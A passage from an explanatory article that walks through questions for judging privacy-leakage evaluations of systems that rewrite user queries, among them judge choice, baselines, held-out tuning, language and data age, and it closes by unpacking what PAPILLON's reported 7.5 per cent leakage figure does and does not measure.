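3. Which judge produced the score, and which version? A change of judge probably explains much of the rise in PAPILLON's leak scores between 2024 and 2026. *PromptPET* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score privacy on 2,182 WildChat queries. These come from the same earlier labelling project as PUPA's comparison queries, but the different judge and list of details make the scores impossible to compare. Other models in a test can matter too. In POLAR-Bench, which scores conversations without a judge, Zheng, Gao and colleagues found that changing the model that asked the questions moved Apertus 70B's privacy score by up to 3.9 points.

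4. How good are the local model's own answers? Unless the system beats them by more than sampling error, there is no good evidence that the leaked details bought any improvement.

5. Did the developers tune the system on different queries from those in the test? If not, its instructions may suit those particular queries and work less well on new ones. Ramírez and colleagues, for example, used 100 training queries to develop their prompts. Li, Yu and Hirschberg went further by tuning on a separate dataset, PUPA-SD, before testing on PUPA. PUPA-SD has 166 queries in which people disclose things about themselves, sometimes without any standard PII.

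6. What languages are the queries in? A system that recognises English names and addresses may miss those in another language, and people have checked PUPA's judge only on English queries. Language can also expose a confusion between datasets. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) introduces a Russian-language benchmark called PII-Bench, which has no connection with the one by Shen and colleagues. It tests whether software can find 13 types of PII, not whether a question requires them.

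7. How old are the queries and the models? People's requests change, and the shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues collected in August 2025 could provide newer material than WildChat. Model age matters even more for a buyer, because a leak rate from 2024 describes a local model that few people would choose today. A newer model may leak less, but that needs a new test, since small models released at about the same time vary widely.

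### What PAPILLON's 7.5 per cent measures

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues describe their best system as "restricting privacy leakage to only 7.5%". A version that answers most of the seven questions would be much longer:

In 2024, PAPILLON used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 237 single-message WildChat queries that had not been used in tuning. A judge model, apparently GPT-4o-mini, found that the prompts for the remote model contained, on average, 7.5 per cent of the personal details listed for each query. GPT-4o-mini had also compiled those lists, under instructions that covered names, companies and places but not health. The judge rated 85.5 per cent of PAPILLON's final answers at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 replies, compared with 81.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B alone.

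The word "restricting" suggests that leakage never exceeds 7.5 per cent, but that figure is an average, and some prompts may have revealed every listed detail. Whether "only" is fair depends on which details leaked and how much the people they describe minded. The paper doesn't report the share of queries with at least one leak or the mix of languages, so even the longer version omits both.
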